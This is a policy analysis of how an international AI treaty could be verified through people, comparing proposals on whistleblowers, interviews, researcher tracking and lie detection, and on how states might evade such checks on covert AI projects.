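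The number of sites could be much larger too. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that inspectors will have to cover these as well. Ten million chips in clusters of 1,000 would make 10,000 sites. The IAEA does about 3,000 verification activities a year at about 1,300 nuclear facilities, and at the same rate per site an AI agency would need about 23,000 a year. Remote monitoring could replace most of the visits, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend it as the main check.

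Chips are most like fissile material when a project needs thousands of them, because inspectors can look for large purchases, unusual power use and undeclared buildings. If a project needed only a few hundred, AI would be more like the chemical industry, where inspectors can sample declared sites but would probably miss a well-hidden one. If a dangerous capability needed only a couple of ordinary-looking servers, verification would be close to that in biology, where a scientist who chose to talk could be the best evidence available.

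## What do proposed AI verification schemes assume about the workforce, and do the assumptions hold?

Researchers who design checks for an AI treaty disagree about how much inspectors could learn from people. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think states could track many of the world's top AI researchers. Harack and colleagues, a large group led from Oxford, call monitoring the relevant people "likely infeasible". Baker and colleagues would use both people and monitoring equipment. These groups disagree partly about facts, such as how many people a secret project needs, and partly about how sure a government must be before it relies on a treaty.

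### Why a research ban depends more on people

Earlier proposals relied less on people. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues listed whistleblowers among several methods, and Scher and Thiergart concentrated on AI chips. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper covers three goals: locating chips, confirming that nobody is using them for large-scale training, and testing finished models. It mentions whistleblowers in one sentence near the end and interviews with insiders only in a footnote.

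That order of priorities suits a treaty that limits only large training runs, but the draft treaty also bans research, which leaves much less physical evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Scher's colleague Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. Until then, inspectors would have to learn about the research from people or from their files.

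The draft treaty would therefore require each government, through an agency, to get to know its researchers working close to forbidden topics, explain the limits to them, punish violations, and give researchers a secure way to report accidental discoveries. Interviews, employment tracking and auditors from the United States and China would be used to check whether governments were doing this honestly.

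### Are there few enough experts to track?

Scher and colleagues argue that there are few enough top researchers to track "a significant fraction of them". The claim is plausible for the 5,000 or so technical staff at the top companies.

But tracking a fraction of the experts helps much less than it seems to, because a state would staff a covert programme with people whom nobody was watching. If the programme recruited at random instead, following 30 per cent of the pool would almost certainly catch at least one member of a 50-person team. If trackers followed all 5,000 current staff but none of the 2,500 who might have left over the previous five years, a team of 170 would need only 7 per cent of those former staff. The value of tracking therefore depends on whether the people outside the register could staff a project by themselves. In China they probably could, since DeepSeek alone credited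 about 140 new people between its V3 and V4 models.

Employment records are also of little use if researchers keep the same employer. A government could ask a known company to move 50 engineers to a secret project on another floor without changing their job titles. Auditors inside the company would be more likely to notice. Scher also suggests monitoring software on work devices, checks on building-entry records, and secure rooms where staff can't bring their phones. Companies already use some of these methods to catch employees who secretly have a second job. These methods would be far more intrusive than a register, and they would work only at organisations that inspectors already knew about.

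The treaty could also make tracking harder when it matters most. If it stopped frontier training, many of the people who do that work would need new jobs. If half of the 5,000 moved in the first year, a project that recruited 170 of them would account for only 7 per cent of the moves, whereas in an ordinary year it would raise departures by a third. Scher and colleagues expect some experts to become unemployed and point to the programme that kept Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. An AI version would cost much more per person. Paying 5,000 people $500,000 each, the bottom of the range that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for senior frontier engineers, would cost $2.5 billion a year. Large governments could afford that, and it might be a cheap way to keep the register accurate.

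Scher's later, more detailed paper on the research ban describes 28 possible measures against three kinds of violator: covert state programmes, established companies, and academics who continue despite the ban. He estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers. For covert projects, he ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering above interviews, and he does not list employment tracking as a separate measure, although intelligence services would look for suspicious hiring.

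He also expects the ban itself to shrink the workforce. Criminal penalties, social stigma and the loss of investment might cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this estimate speculative. If the number of people fell in proportion, the 5,000 would become 50 to 500. They would make slow progress if they were scattered among universities and private homes, but they could be enough to advance the frontier if one state project gathered them together. The ban would therefore do much more to stop rogue academics than to stop a covert state programme, whose staff would be working on their government's orders.

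### Does a violation need hundreds of people?

Baker and colleagues start instead from the size of the project team. They propose six layers of checking, each designed to detect violations by itself if fully developed. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use external devices that either intercept data passing between chips or measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. States could start using these three quickly because they need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues say their reliability is unclear.

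Proposed verification schemes assume there will be hundreds of potential witnesses because large models have had hundreds of credited contributors. That was reasonable for the models examined, but DeepSeek and Moonshot have since come close to the frontier with about 150 to 170 people, and AI agents may reduce the number further.

The assumption also applies only to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. For smaller uses of a frontier model, Baker and colleagues doubt that people-based checks would be robust, because so few people are needed. As compute requirements fall, more of the dangerous work could fit below their threshold. For example, their proposal would not cover ten engineers with 16 chips and a published method.

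Counting whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as three layers may also exaggerate the protection they give. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of exposing a project in a year, together they would have a 49 per cent chance. But a state that picked a small, loyal team and watched it closely would weaken all three at once. If all three always failed together, the combined chance would stay at 20 per cent. Chip monitoring can fail for quite different reasons, so adding it to one people-based layer would probably help more than adding a second people-based layer.

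Baker and colleagues are most persuasive when they argue that people could expose attempts to cheat the monitoring equipment. A state might need experts to find a flaw in a chip's security, tamper with the chips, or slip an altered design into a factory. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told them that a design change normally passes through several levels of approval, so many people would know about it. An academic in hardware security estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 researchers in the field, including graduate students. Another estimated that Europe has 200 or more serious researchers.

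These groups are small enough for inspectors to know well. If there were 400 such people, 100 analysts would each have four to track. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could identify most of the leading ones and give them a chance to report. But academics are unlikely to know how many such people work in secret for intelligence agencies, and neither estimate covers China. Tracking would also help only after governments had installed the monitoring equipment, much of which does not exist yet.

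### Can a state keep its people silent?

Harack and colleagues doubt people-based checks mainly because a government can show inspectors what a particular team is doing but can't easily prove that no other team exists. Chips are easier to account for because their supply is limited, and a secret project can't use the chips that inspectors have already accounted for. The supply of experts isn't limited in this way. After inspectors had accounted for 5,000 researchers, the state could still train another 170.

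They also think a state has too many ways to control its own people. It could give inspectors detailed records of how it recruits and manages staff while privately using loyalty tests and threats. It could keep forbidden work away from anyone inspectors were allowed to interview. It could warn possible whistleblowers that it would find out who had talked, or punish everyone who might have. AI systems might one day monitor all the key staff, but inspectors would still need proof that nobody else was involved, and the monitoring records would be an attractive target for spies.

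Baker and colleagues propose partial checks on a company's list of relevant employees. Inspectors could compare the list with publications and social media, test whether each person knows what the job requires, and see whether the number of staff is normal for that kind of work. If the company sent impostors or left people out, some of the people it did send might tell the inspectors. These checks could work at a known company, but not at a secret institute that never submitted a list. Baker and colleagues also accept that, even at a known company, a state might divide up the work and choose its staff well enough for every accomplice to lie.

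A whistleblower programme also has to limit how much participants reveal, or governments won't accept it. In an extreme version described by Harack and colleagues, each employee gives a yes-or-no answer in a neutral building and both sides see only the combined result. This would protect commercial and military secrets, but false alarms would make it nearly useless. If 5,000 people took part and one in 1,000 gave a false "yes" by mistake or out of spite, each round would produce about five false accusations, with no details for inspectors to follow up. Baker and colleagues would let employees describe the suspected violation in general terms and say where to look. This would give inspectors more information, but it would also reveal more to anyone using the programme to steal secrets.

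History partly supports Harack and colleagues. The Soviet bioweapons programme, which controlled its scientists tightly, suffered far fewer damaging betrayals than Los Alamos, which needed scarce experts quickly. A country that had to recruit abroad for an AI project might have the same problem as Los Alamos, but China probably would not.

Better lie detection could change this, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing it because governments could abuse it. Scher suggests funding research, and thinks even a weak signal could help investigators decide where to look. He notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency polygraph all their staff, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Suppose inspectors tested 5,000 researchers, 50 of whom were secretly breaking the treaty, with a test that caught 80 per cent of liars and wrongly flagged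 10 per cent of honest people. It would flag 40 violators and 495 innocent people. That would narrow the search, but an accusation based on the test alone would usually be wrong.

Scher also proposes sting operations, in which investigators pretend to recruit for a secret project. These could make researchers suspicious of private offers, including genuine ones from criminals or foreign agents. But stings would do little to stop a government from recruiting its own citizens, because it could invite them to an official meeting.

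### What happens after someone talks?

To encourage people to come forward, Scher and colleagues' draft would cancel any contract that stopped someone from reporting a violation, and would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe travel. They cite a 1992 US law that set aside up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. They suggest financial incentives in one place, but warn in another that governments may see these as paying citizens to betray their country. In his later paper, Scher favours strong incentives and cites as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

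Two rules in the draft treaty could undo much of this work. The treaty's technical body would have to pass everything it received to both the United States and China. The draft protects a whistleblower's name, but the details of a report might identify the person. If only three of the 50 people on a project had seen a document described in the report, their government could find the whistleblower without the name. A scientist who understood this might prefer to go directly to a foreign intelligence service.

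The other problem is that, under the draft, any surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory, even after a credible whistleblower report. Scher later proposed international search warrants approved by a judge appointed with the host country's consent, which might prevent vetoes of individual inspections. A rival that believed the report could also impose sanctions or leave the treaty. But people will take fewer risks to report a violation if they doubt that anyone can investigate it.

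Harack and colleagues add that a government may keep quiet about a violation to protect the spy who revealed it. The spy is in more danger if the project is small, since fewer people could have provided the information.

### Disagreements about facts and about standards

The table compares what each proposal takes for granted.

| Proposal | People a violation would take | People inspectors would need to cover | What the checks must achieve |
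|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Many for a large project, perhaps a few for a new approach to AI | A significant fraction of top researchers | Justified confidence that nobody is secretly working towards superintelligence |
| Baker and colleagues | Usually hundreds | Relevant staff at AI developers and their suppliers | Detection of forbidden work that uses thousands of chips for months |
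| Harack and colleagues | No estimate, but a state could find enough loyal people | Everyone who could take part | Checks that work even for military and intelligence projects |
| Scher | No single estimate, because violators range from states to academics | Thousands or tens of thousands | More confidence than a government would otherwise have |

There is less disagreement about the size of the pool than the conclusions suggest. Harack and colleagues give no alternative to the figure of 5,000. They think inspectors would have to account for everyone who could take part in a violation, whereas Scher and colleagues think a large share of the best researchers would be enough. The groups also overlap, so the three documents are not the work of opposing camps. Aaron Scher co-wrote both the draft treaty and the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford report and the six-layer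 proposal. Neither has contradicted himself, because the Oxford report states that its authors do not necessarily agree with everything in it.

The proposals disagree more substantially about how many people a violation would take. Baker and colleagues' scheme depends on a violation involving many people, while Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop a different kind of AI unnoticed. Small companies have come close to the frontier, which suggests that the number needed with current methods is somewhere in between. Nobody has comparable evidence for a new approach, because nobody knows what it would be.

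They also disagree about what governments would accept. Harack and colleagues think no state would agree to thorough interviews about matters central to its security. They cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his regime protected itself. A government can therefore refuse access for reasons unrelated to cheating. Scher and colleagues expect governments to become more willing once their leaders believe that superintelligence could kill everyone. They may be right, but such leaders would also want much stronger proof that rivals were complying.

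The draft treaty is based on the view that a single secret project, anywhere in the world, could threaten everyone, so it needs more certainty than almost any other treaty has required. Yet its research ban relies heavily on interviews, tracking and whistleblowers, which provide the least certain evidence. The best defence of the treaty is that the alternative is worse. The draft acknowledges that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

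### How much certainty does an agreement need?

A simple model shows why some agreements can tolerate weak evidence. Let *q* be the chance that the other side tries to cheat, *d* the chance of detecting this in time to prevent any harm, *L* the loss if the cheating succeeds, and *B* the benefit of having the agreement. A government gains from staying in if *q* × (1 − *d*) × *L* is less than *B*, or equivalently, if *d* is greater than 1 − *B* ÷ (*q* × *L*).

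Suppose the agreement is worth 5 units and there is a 20 per cent chance that the other side will try to cheat. If successful cheating would cause a loss of 20 units, the expected loss is 4 units, so the agreement is worth keeping even with no chance of detection. If the loss would be 100 units, the chance of detection must exceed 75 per cent. If its members were as likely to talk as the scientists at Los Alamos, a secret project of 500 people would have about a 22 per cent chance of exposure in one year and 71 per cent over five years, so even this favourable case falls short of the 75 per cent needed.

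Deterrence could close the gap. If fear of exposure cut the chance of the other side trying to cheat from 20 to 5 per cent, a 22 per cent chance of detection would be more than enough. But people-based checks would have to deter a government that had chosen its team carefully and knew how unlikely its members were to talk.

| Type of agreement | What a government could gain by cheating | Who would probably know | Could weak people-based evidence be enough? |
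|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting AI accidents | It avoids embarrassment or hides a weakness | Company staff, and often outside victims | Usually |
| A joint research project | It takes results or equipment for its own use | Staff from several countries working together | Usually |
| Safety tests and security rules at known companies | Its companies save time and money | Hundreds of employees | Often, in open societies |
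| A limit on very large training runs | It gets a more capable model | Researchers, managers and data-centre staff | Only alongside checks on chips |
| A ban on AI research | It may gain a lasting lead | Perhaps a few dozen people | No |
| Limits on military AI | It gains an advantage in war | Vetted staff who are bound by secrecy | No |

Joint projects are the easiest to verify because each country can send its own people and see the results. Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify them today. Sharing knowledge about AI risks is also possible now, if the country sharing it can accept some risk of misuse.

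Rules for known companies could work well because many employees would notice a violation. Baker and colleagues give the example of security practices that affect most people's daily work. If a treaty required staff to use a special device to open model files, and a company had never issued any, hundreds of employees could report it. Harack and colleagues similarly expect whistleblower schemes to be useful in fairly open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in military or secret government projects.

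Limits on military AI would be much harder to verify through people. Staff already expect their governments to punish them for talking, and an inspector who interviewed them might learn about weapons that the treaty did not cover. According to Harack and colleagues, each side checked nuclear weapons agreements by its own means, without inspectors, until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. But the satellites that could see missile silos can't see what a few dozen researchers are working on.

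Witnesses also provide less protection if a violation takes less time, so members of an agreement that depended on people would need to review regularly how quickly a secret project could succeed.

Scher and colleagues would introduce their treaty in stages, beginning with openness and confidence-building measures. People-based methods suit those early stages because governments could set up interviews and whistleblower programmes while engineers were still developing the equipment to monitor chips. But the limits on training and research should not come into force much before that equipment is ready. Otherwise, a government that intended to cheat could start a secret project while the other side had little to rely on except witnesses.
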